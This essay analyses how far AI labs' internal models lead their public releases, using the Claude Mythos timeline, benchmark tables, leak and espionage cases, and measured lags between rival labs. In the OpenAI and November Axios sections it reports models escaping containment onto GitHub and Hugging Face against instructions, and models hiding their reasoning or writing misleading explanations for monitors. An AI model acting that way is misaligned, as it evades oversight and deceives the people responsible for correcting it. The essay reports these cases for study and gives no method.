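METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace depended partly on models that the public could not use. Labs never release some of these models, so the useful measure of the gap between internal and public models is how long the public waits for any model that is equally good. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest recent case, because the company published both the date its staff began using the model and detailed test results.

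### Claude Mythos from February to June

Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. For the first time, it set aside 24 hours to check a new model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, in case the model damaged the company's systems. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). The published scores come from the final version, so staff may not have had all of that version's abilities on the first day.

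The public learned of the model through a leak. On 26 March Anthropic confirmed to Fortune (2026) that a small group of customers was already testing it. The company announced it on 7 April, six weeks after staff had begun using it, and gave access to more than 40 organisations, including Google and Microsoft. The terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity, so they could not openly use it to speed up their own AI research.

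Anthropic said it did not release Mythos Preview generally because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company's safety policy did not require it to hold the model back. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to release this version to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that Graham expected other companies to release models with similar abilities in six to 18 months. R&D World wrote that a chip shortage had probably also played a part, since Anthropic was already having trouble serving its existing customers.

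In early June Anthropic extended access to more than 200 companies and governments. On 9 June it announced Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for approved users, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Anthropic (2026) describes these as two configurations of one new model, so the public never got Mythos Preview itself, but Fable 5 is about as strong. Epoch AI scored Fable 5 at 162.5 on its capabilities index, and outside estimates had put Mythos Preview at about 161.

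The period from 24 February to 9 June is 105 days, about three and a half months. Many people had to wait longer because the US government put export controls on Fable 5. The government also restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In late June, after four months, *Beware delaying public deployment* still counted Mythos as unreleased.

Even after Fable 5 came out, the public was still waiting for full access for some work, because the model passes certain requests about cybersecurity and biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and limits help with advanced AI development. Anthropic's researchers could therefore keep an advantage in AI research even after the public had a model of the same general strength. But customers do not have to wait for Anthropic if a rival offers an equally good model, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 before Fable 5 came out.

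### The size of the step

On 7 April the strongest models on general sale included Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. R&D World found that Mythos Preview led on 17 of the 18 benchmarks it compared. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software problems) | 77.8 | 53.4 | 57.7 | 54.2 |
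| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 64.7 | 53.1 | 52.1 | 51.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 82.0 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 68.5 |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 79.6 | 72.7 | 75.0 | not reported |
| USAMO 2026 (olympiad mathematics) | 97.6 | 42.3 | 95.2 | 74.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.5 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 94.3 |

The size of the lead depends heavily on which public model and which test are used for comparison. On the mathematics olympiad, Mythos Preview beat Anthropic's public model by 55 points but GPT-5.4 by only 2.4, so a customer willing to change supplier was hardly behind. On SWE-bench Pro, it beat every public model in the table by at least 20 points. No model could lead by much on the science test because several were already close to the top mark.

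Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher on AECI, Anthropic's own capabilities index, than Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. Anthropic's models had previously improved by about 15.5 points a year, so an 8-point gain would have taken about six months. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd also describes the step as about six months of progress in two months.

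Anthropic calculated how much steeper the trend had become by fitting one straight line to its older models and another to its newer ones. The newer line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on which model Anthropic chose as the turning point. The highest figure comes from starting the newer line at Opus 4.6, the model just before Mythos Preview, so it depends almost entirely on the jump between those two models.

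The two-month figure also counts from one announcement to the next. Todd notes that it would be three months if a full release had followed a month after the announcement. But the public had to wait until June for a model of this class, four months after Opus 4.6. Gaining eight points in four months is a pace of 24 points a year, about one and a half times the old rate.

Todd thinks the most likely explanations for the step are chance, catching up, or an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous best model, which suggests it was about five times larger. If Anthropic used far more computing power than usual to train it, the company brought forward some later progress and could not make a jump that large with every new model. This is a good objection to extending the steep line into the future, but it does not make the April gap any smaller,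 because staff had the larger model and the public did not.

The choice of benchmarks is a more serious problem for measuring the gap. AECI draws on hundreds, most of them internal to Anthropic, and few were hard enough to test Mythos Preview properly. Anthropic calls the selection its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable set could make the model look better or worse. Todd's best guess is that AECI gives more weight than Epoch AI's index to long coding tasks, at which Mythos was especially good. He would still watch AECI more closely, because those skills could help AI speed up AI research.

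Outside estimates placed Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's existing industry-wide trend, not above it. A reader of Todd's article pointed out that these estimates only converted Anthropic's own scores to Epoch AI's scale, so they are not independent evidence. The estimates are compatible with a steep rise in AECI because Anthropic's earlier models had been behind the best ones from other companies, so a big step for Anthropic could be an ordinary one for the industry.

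Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. The company's analysis put Opus 4.7 about 1.0 AECI points above its old trend and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above it. Allowing for the trend's small rise over those nine days, Opus 4.7 was about 4.5 points behind Mythos Preview. Anthropic's analysis used a rate of 13.6 points a year, so by this measure, customers using its newest public model in mid-April were about four months of progress behind its staff.

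Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and said earlier AI models had not helped significantly. It based this on interviews with the researchers involved but could not publish the details. Any speed-up from Mythos itself would appear only in the models Anthropic built with it.

### Model 2 and its successors

Anthropic disclosed the first of those models, an unreleased "Model 2", in a risk report on 14 August. Staff were using it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, longer independent tasks and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks but a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic had no plans to release the model.

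Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell, and that Model 2 was one of them. A company that keeps a model internal is therefore not necessarily hoarding it. Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the model might be kept private because it is highly specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or too helpful to other developers.

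By Mowshowitz's account, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on AECI, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. The older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, higher than Mythos 5, so a difference of a few points probably means little, but Model 2 beat both by at least 8 points. A lab could be only a month ahead on an average of many tests and considerably further ahead in AI research, the ability most likely to make a lead compound.

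Anthropic was less confident in its judgement of Model 2 than in its judgements in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements between models. The company therefore shares some of the outside world's uncertainty about the gap.

METR learned of two later models during its work at Anthropic. The Indian Express lists them with the periods in which their training finished:

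| Model | End of training, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Model 2 | July |
| Model 3 | August–September |
| Model 4 | September–October |

Anthropic finished a new internal model roughly every month or two, but these dates do not show how much better each one was. The codenames Anthropic gave METR differ from the names it uses internally, so outsiders cannot easily match the models to products.

In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. If it is about as capable as Model 4, the public waited one or two months for that level after training ended. If it only matches Model 3, the wait was more like two or three months, and the public is still waiting for the equivalent of Model 4.

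### What is known of OpenAI's models

OpenAI has published nothing as precise about when its staff get a new model, but it has repeatedly confirmed that it has stronger models than the ones it sells. In March 2026 it closed its video generator Sora and said it needed the chips for coding, business customers and an unreleased model called Spud. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, a source told Axios that OpenAI was finishing a similar model, which it also planned to offer only to a small group of companies.

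The best-documented case is a research model that became known for its mathematics in May. OpenAI disclosed in July that it had withdrawn the model from internal use over safety concerns. Among other things, the model had broken out onto the internet and posted its test results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, despite an instruction to keep them private. OpenAI then improved its safeguards and let staff use the model again, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports.

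OpenAI reported the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened, so the company must have had the model by May. By the time OpenAI disclosed the incident, its staff had had access for more than two months, except while the model was withdrawn, and the public still had none. The model's strength in mathematics is not evidence of an equal lead in other areas.

A day after that disclosure, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. One was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual restrictions, and OpenAI described another as "an even more capable pre-release model". OpenAI staff were also working with Astra-class models in August. The company launched GPT-6 Astra in September, after slowing the release because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Staff therefore had Astra-class models at least a few weeks before the launch, and possibly much earlier.

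On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay with figures on the company's progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous They Can't Control It* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the essay's publication as transparency. Pretraining figures can give outsiders some warning of what is coming, but they are a poor guide to what a finished model can do, because much of the recent progress has come from later stages of training.

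### The Axios report of November 2026

Two days later Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside the companies. These people described leaps in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research, and an unreleased version of Claude had just helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

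These people worried mainly about control. They said the companies had found it difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain the models in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Yeni Safak reports that employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. If the companies kept them internal, the gap between internal and public models would grow with every new model.

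OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might delay or withhold models even at its own expense. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining a recent model to strengthen security. In these replies, neither company disputed having stronger models than it sold.

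More than two dozen sources at two companies make it very likely that the stronger models exist and that many employees are alarmed by them. But "far more capable" is not a measurement, and employees' first impressions of a new model can be too favourable. In the early weeks of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff credited it with several major independent research contributions. When the company checked, some contributions were real but smaller than staff had thought, and in other cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

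The phrase could also be true of some abilities but not others. Model 2 had only a small overall lead over Mythos 5 in July, but Anthropic has finished at least two more models since then.

### A rough range

In 2026 the public has probably waited between one and four months for abilities that the leading labs' staff already had. Mythos Preview is near the top of that range and Astra may be near the bottom. GPT-4 was released seven months after its training ended, so a longer wait is possible, but there is no good evidence of one that long this year.

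The capability gap depends on the pace of progress as well as the length of the delay. METR's chart implies that Anthropic now gains about 29 AECI points a year, or 2.4 a month. At that pace, a one-month delay would leave the public 2.4 points behind, and a four-month delay nearly 10. Those gaps equal two to eight months of progress at the old pace of about 15 points a year. Measured gaps have ranged from 1.5 points (Model 2 over Mythos 5) to about 8 (Mythos Preview over Opus 4.6). A reasonable overall range is therefore one to eight months of progress at the old pace, though the gap in AI research may be larger than the average.

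Outsiders cannot estimate the lead much more precisely, because the necessary dates and scores are mostly private. Labs announce releases but seldom say when staff first used a model. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026), and the August report covered events only up to 15 July. A lab could train a model, use it for months and replace it between two reports. METR saw newer scores, but only at Anthropic, which redacted much of the detail.

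California requires the largest developers to report regularly on the risks of using their models internally. But they file these reports privately, and Transformer found that the law sets no minimum for what the reports must contain.

A complete list of models and dates would still leave out how much computing power staff use to run them, and a lab can get better results from the same model by using far more. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do.

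## What lets a secret lead become known

Four things about an unreleased model can leak from a lab: the fact that it exists, what it can do, how the lab made it, and its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). News that the model exists or is unusually capable ends the surprise for the outside world, but only the method and the weights directly help a rival.

| What gets out | Who can give it away | What helps the lab keep it | What a rival gains |
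|---|---|---|---|
| The model's existence | Any employee, customer or outside tester who has heard of it | Telling few people, having no launch to prepare | Nothing it can build on |
| Its abilities | Anyone who has used it or seen its results | Letting only a small group use it | A hint about which research pays off |
| The method | Researchers, and anyone who can read their code and notes | Small teams that each know one part, low staff turnover | Time saved, if it has the chips and staff to use the method |
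| The weights | The few people with access to them, or an intruder | Strong computer security | A finished copy, if it has the chips to run it |

The public and a lab's rivals can therefore find out at different times. A lab might keep its lead for months after a newspaper has described its best model, or lose it to a spy while the public still knows nothing.

### The Mythos drafts

The public learned about Claude Mythos on 26 March 2026 because Anthropic had left drafts of its web pages publicly accessible. According to *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to the company's blog were exposed, including a draft announcement of the model. Two security researchers, Roy Paz and Alexandre Pauwels, had separately found the material.

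In the draft, Anthropic described Mythos as larger than its Opus models and by far the most powerful it had developed, with much higher scores than Opus 4.6 in coding, reasoning and cybersecurity. It planned to start with a small group of customers because of the hacking risk and the cost. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), the draft had two versions that differed only in the model's name. Anthropic blamed human error for the leak and closed off the files.

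Outsiders thus learned that the model existed and roughly what it could do. Rivals also learned that training a larger model had worked, which hints at the method, but the reports mention no technical details or weights.

Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for 30 days when a mistake revealed it, and the company announced it 12 days later. If Anthropic had always planned to announce it on 7 April, the mistake cut less than a third off the 42 days that Mythos would otherwise have stayed secret. Detailed test results came only with the announcement, so for those 12 days outsiders could not tell how large the improvement was.

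This leak happened because Anthropic was preparing a launch. A lab that meant to hide a model permanently would not draft an announcement or brief customers. Anthropic also gave Mythos to several groups of outside testers, including government bodies, and the exposed files included plans for a retreat where the heads of European companies would try unreleased Claude capabilities. These arrangements help a lab test or sell its model, but they also increase the number of people who know about it.

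### People who talk

In November 2023, people inside OpenAI told reporters about a supposedly very powerful project called Q*. OpenAI released the resulting model, o1, ten months later. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck counts this as a ten-month secret, even though the project's name had been in the news throughout. Outsiders knew the project existed and had heard exaggerated claims about it, but they didn't know how it worked. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew.

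Reporters have since learned about unreleased models more quickly. By March 2026, they knew the codename of OpenAI's next model, Spud, and what Sam Altman had told staff about it. Axios cited more than two dozen people in its November report on unreleased models.

A single employee would find it harder to convince anyone. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* describes a researcher posting that the intelligence explosion has begun, and predicts that many people would dismiss the claim as hype because they have heard so many like it. Commenters suggested that a whistleblower would need logs of the model at work, examples of its research or a large amount of internal correspondence. But this evidence is also the most likely to reveal how the model works, so a whistleblower who wants only to warn the public may have to choose between being vague and giving away trade secrets.

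Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes executives' fear that staff could release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. Whistleblower law and the way a lab treats staff who talk to outsiders both affect how often staff face the choice of whether to disclose a secret.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, had all worked on AI safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face.

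On 8 October the three fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's leaders. Korbak wrote that the only reason he had heard for his dismissal was the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety groups. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

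OpenAI replied the next day that it had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and promised to keep working with outside assessors, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. OpenAI did not say what information the three had mishandled. If they passed on details of how it trains its models, the company was protecting its method. If they told METR what the models could do or how hard it was to monitor them, the dismissals cut off information that helps outsiders but is of little use to rivals.

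The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi also expected the dismissals to discourage people from speaking, including at other labs.

Staff did not stop talking altogether, because Axios found its two dozen sources less than eight weeks later. Nobody knows how many more would have spoken otherwise. An earlier case also suggests that dismissals don't end leaks. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, and Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* noted that news of the dismissals had also leaked.

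The dismissals may affect people who deal with outsiders under their own names more than they affect anonymous sources. An anonymous source can tell a reporter that a model is alarming. An evaluator such as METR can find out how capable the model is, but only if employees are willing to answer its questions. If those employees become cautious, the public may still hear that a strong model exists but learn less about what it can do.

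### How much more insiders know

Buck estimated how far into the future an outside researcher would have to see to learn as much that is useful for AI safety as someone working at a lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Buck's median guess was 2.5 months, and the lab employees Buck asked gave a similar answer.

This is an informal guess about an outsider who talks to lab staff all the time and hears the industry's rumours. An ordinary reader of the news would be further behind. Employees don't know everything either, because labs keep some work from most of their own staff and each lab hides its secrets from the others. Buck thought a technical employee knew more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't.

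Buck thought insiders gained more from knowing how labs train models to behave safely and how their leaders react to signs of trouble than from knowing what new models can do, because labs usually released new models soon after testing them. Buck ranked knowledge of technical methods last, because open-weight models were not far behind and revealed much about how training works. But Buck added that the developers of open-weight models had probably copied some abilities by distillation, so their methods could be further behind than their scores.

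Buck expected the insiders' advantage to shrink while competition forced labs to release models quickly. But if one lab pulled far ahead, it could delay its releases, and rumours might also stop. The same 2.5-month advantage would also matter more if research sped up.

### How the model was made

AI 2027's *Security Forecast* and the research organisation RAND both treat protecting weights and protecting methods as separate problems. A lab can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are in code, documents, messages and the memories of its staff. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways a method could get out. Experts consulted for the paper thought that even the least capable adversaries could exploit human weaknesses. A valuable idea is often short enough to pass on in a conversation, so employees can give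 one away without meaning to, at a conference or over dinner.

Their main remedy is to divide the work so that few people know all of it. This probably works less well when the lead comes from one idea that a researcher could explain in a sentence, because every team that uses the idea has to know it. If the lead comes from thousands of small improvements, as Hanson expected, no single person could carry them all to a rival.

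Strict division also slows research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think labs could adopt the basic protections quickly, but stopping the most capable governments might require isolated buildings, official vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. OpenAI experienced a milder version of this slowdown in August, when new security restrictions cut the affected research's use of Astra-class models by more than half. A lab that hides its methods to stay ahead may therefore lose some of the speed that gave it the lead.

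A secret lead can also become known when staff leave. Xuechen Li, one of about 20 early engineers on xAI's Grok model, resigned in July 2025 to join OpenAI. A month later xAI sued him, alleging that he had taken secrets that could save competitors billions of dollars and years of work, according to The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025). Li has denied wrongdoing. A company suing a former employee has an incentive to exaggerate the value of its secrets, so the claim about "years of work" is weak evidence of how large xAI's lead was.

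xAI also sued OpenAI in September 2025, and Judge Rita Lin permanently dismissed the case in June 2026. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI persuaded Li to reveal secrets or that former xAI staff used stolen information in their new jobs. The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge* explains that, in her view, asking a candidate about past work is not the same as persuading them to reveal secrets. A rival can therefore legally hire people who know how a model was made and ask about their experience, though those people may not bring documents or reveal protected details.

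Good figures on how many researchers move between labs are hard to find, but a dispute over consumer devices gives some idea of how many people can move to a rival company. OpenAI says 400 Apple employees have joined it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*. Apple accuses OpenAI of taking its secrets by hiring its employees, and OpenAI now accuses Apple of learning about an unreleased device from someone who spent only six months at OpenAI. Neither company has proved its claims.

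The criminal case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how slowly the law works. Prosecutors said he began taking confidential files in May 2022 and continued for about a year. A grand jury indicted him in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. In August a judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

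If the files had contained the secret behind an eight-month lead, that lead could have ended more than a year before the indictment. The threat of prison may still discourage others. Ding took designs for Google's chips and for the systems that connect thousands of them, not a finished AI model. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that his Chinese start-up told potential backers it needed only to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. But it would have had to obtain the chips and build the data centre first. A lab that already had plenty of chips could use a stolen training method much sooner.

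### The weights

A thief who copies a model's weights doesn't have to understand how the lab made the model. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) points out that to get a frontier model, the thief would have to steal the weights before release, which makes unreleased models the most valuable target.

RAND's scale for labs' security against theft runs from level 1 to level 5. At level 3, a lab can probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. At level 4, it can probably stop most ordinary operations by the most capable governments, and at level 5 it might stop most of their highest-priority ones. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, puts the leading labs at about level 3. In 2025, Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as in line with level 2. By these estimates, a determined government would have a better chance of stealing a secret model than a commercial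 rival would. An American lab would also take an enormous legal risk by running a competitor's stolen weights, while a foreign government might never be held liable in court.

Most known lapses exposed something less than the weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned about the design of its models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models, according to Delaney and Acharya. In April 2026 unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor on the day Anthropic announced it. People with access to a model can learn what it does, and might distil it if they keep that access long enough, but they don't have the weights and the lab can shut them out.

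The April case also shows that bringing in partners adds risk, because each organisation or contractor with access gives intruders another way in. A lab that shared a model with nobody would avoid that risk, though its own staff and servers would still be targets.

### Months are easier than decades

A lab might need to hide its lead for only a few months, which gives people less time to talk and rivals less time to use what they hear.

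Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, has a simple formula for how likely a secret is to come out:

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

L is the chance of at least one leak that exposes the secret, t is the time in years, N is the number of people who know, and p is the chance that any one of them gives it away in a year, deliberately or by accident. Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders had exposed. For the US government's internet surveillance programme PRISM and the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, the figure was about 4 in a million. For the FBI's flawed forensic tests, it was 245 in a million. At the highest rate, the formula gives these chances of a leak:

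| People who know | Within 8 months | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.8% | 26% |
| 500 | 7% | 94% |
| 5,000 | 38% | almost 100% |

So 500 people would probably keep a secret for eight months but almost certainly not for 25 years.

But AI labs leak much more readily than these rates suggest. Grimes chose figures that make leaks look rarer, for example by counting all 30,000 staff of the National Security Agency as if they knew about PRISM. Jasmine Wang guessed that the 1,386 people who signed a petition for slower AI development were 8–10% of the staff at frontier labs, which implies a total of around 15,000. At Grimes's highest rate, only about four of them would leak in a year, yet Axios talked to more than two dozen people for a single report. A lab whose staff all use a secret model should therefore expect the model's existence to come out within months.

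A very small group could still keep the secret. If people at a lab leaked at ten times Grimes's highest rate, a group of 50 would have only about a 7% chance of exposing it in eight months. But a lab can't get much research out of a model that only 50 people may use, unless AI does most of the research.

*Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* describes a lab where a handful of scientists direct thousands of AI workers. These workers cannot quit or go home, and the company can read all their messages. The lab could move other employees to unrelated projects and use AI to watch for leaks. Kokotajlo expects such a project to involve fewer people than Google's Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, or Maven, its work on military drone footage. Both became public after employees objected. The post's writer thinks a secret intelligence explosion is plausible but somewhat unlikely.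 One reviewer doubted that a lab would reorganise itself so quickly or ignore its employees' wishes so completely. AI workers might also expose the secret, since incidents during tests have already revealed unreleased models.

Satellite pictures show a lab's data centres but not what the chips inside are doing, and a data centre that serves customers looks much like one that runs AI researchers. An analyst might notice that a lab had far more chips than its public products required, but only if they knew how many people used those products and how much computing power each answer took. Such evidence could show that a lab was doing something large in private, but would reveal little about what its model could do.

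A rival that learns the method still needs time to use it. If a lead has to last eight months and a rival hears of the method after five, the rival has three months to train a model. If the lead had to last 25 years, the same leak would leave the rival ample time. But a thief who stole the weights and had enough chips could start using the model almost at once.

### The atomic bomb and public-key cryptography

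The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Most of them knew only what their own jobs required, and the American public learned of the bomb when it destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the project's Los Alamos laboratory, had given Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that June.

The Manhattan Project kept its secret from tens of thousands of its own workers by dividing up the work, but the physicists designing the bomb had to know the design, and it took only one of them to leak it. An AI lab would have the same weakness, because even if AI did most of the research, the few scientists directing it would know the most valuable parts.

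The Soviet Union knew the design of the American bomb but still needed four years to test its own, because it had to produce plutonium on an industrial scale. Knowing the design saved time, but most of the work remained. Chips are a similar constraint in AI, but leading labs and some governments already have many of them. A rival that obtained a lab's method might therefore need only months to catch up.

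One discovery that did not leak was public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ realised in 1970 that it was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ acknowledged their work only in 1997.

Secrecy was much easier at GCHQ than it would be at an AI lab. Few people knew about the discovery, they worked for an agency whose work was secret, and GCHQ had no customers to impress or investors to reassure. As far as outsiders know, it also made little use of the discovery at the time, so there was little for them to notice. If a lab used a secret model to speed up all its research, outsiders would have much more to notice, starting with the quality of its next products.

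GCHQ kept Cocks's discovery secret for 24 years but had the method to itself for only about four. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the basic idea in the United States in 1976, and a year later three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method as Cocks. An AI lab needs to keep its secret for far less time, but it has several well-funded rivals working on the same problems, whereas in 1973 very few people outside governments were studying cryptography.

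## How quickly rivals catch up, and what changes when several labs are ahead

A rival can also end a lab's lead by independently making the same discovery, as American cryptographers did with GCHQ's method. AI developers usually catch up within months, whether through independent discovery or other means. Nearly all published measurements of this delay compare publicly available models, so they are a better guide to how quickly released capabilities spread than to how long private leads last.

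### Measured lags

Most measurements are of open-weight models, because anyone can test them. Nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight, so the figures for Chinese and open-weight models overlap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists Epoch's findings since 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives the first figures for hacking skills from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

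| Who was behind | Skills | Period | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | General | January 2023 – October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | General | January – May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models | General | 2023 – 2025 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | Hacking | January – September 2025 | 6–10 months | AISI |
| Open-weight models | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
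| Open-weight models | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

The measured lag depends heavily on what counts as catching up. For its 2026 figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available each day and found the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. Because scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required it to have the higher score outright, the lag rose from four months to six, a bigger change than the one between 2025 and 2026.

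For the Chinese figure, Epoch AI treated two models as equal if their scores were within one point, which probably explains part of the difference from the open-weight figures. The Chinese lag averaged seven months but ranged from four to 14. A lag grows each month until a new model reduces it, and the 14-month gap came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found similarly uneven progress among open models, which didn't match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024 but matched the much newer GPT-4o that December.

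Public benchmarks may make followers look closer than they are. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured the time between the first closed model reaching a given score and the first open model doing so. The gap was four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers mostly can't see. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. But some of the difference may come from the testing, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores.

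The lag also depends on the skill being measured. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as good at short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On long simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in hacking, but judged its overall ability to be level with that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older (CAISI, 2026).

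Epoch AI's later figure for hacking does not necessarily mean that Chinese labs have slowed down. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with models from before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both made unusually large jumps in hacking ability. It warned that open-weight developers might not repeat those jumps as quickly. The two organisations also use different tests.

The gap between the leading American labs matters more to the question of one lab's lead, and it is much shorter. Between 5 February and 16 April 2026, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta each released a flagship model that scored between 155.1 and 156.6 in the table Epoch AI published that May. A more expensive version of OpenAI's model reached 157.7. The 1.5-point spread between the standard versions equals about five weeks of progress at 15 points a year and is smaller than the uncertainty in any single score.

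### Allowing for unreleased models

A lab with a much stronger unreleased model would look no further ahead in any of these figures. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate may be too low. The size of the error depends on how long each side holds its models back:

real lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose a follower's public models are four months behind the leader's. If the leader's staff get each model three months before the public does, and the follower's staff get theirs one month before, the real lag is 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 months. The real lag equals the public lag if both labs wait equally long before release, and is shorter if the follower waits longer.

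Outsiders seldom know how long the leading lab or its rivals keep models internal before releasing them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, reports that Chinese labs seem to be shifting from open releases to keeping their best models proprietary. If they also start keeping models internal for longer, published figures will increasingly overstate how far behind they are.

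### Mythos and GPT-5.5

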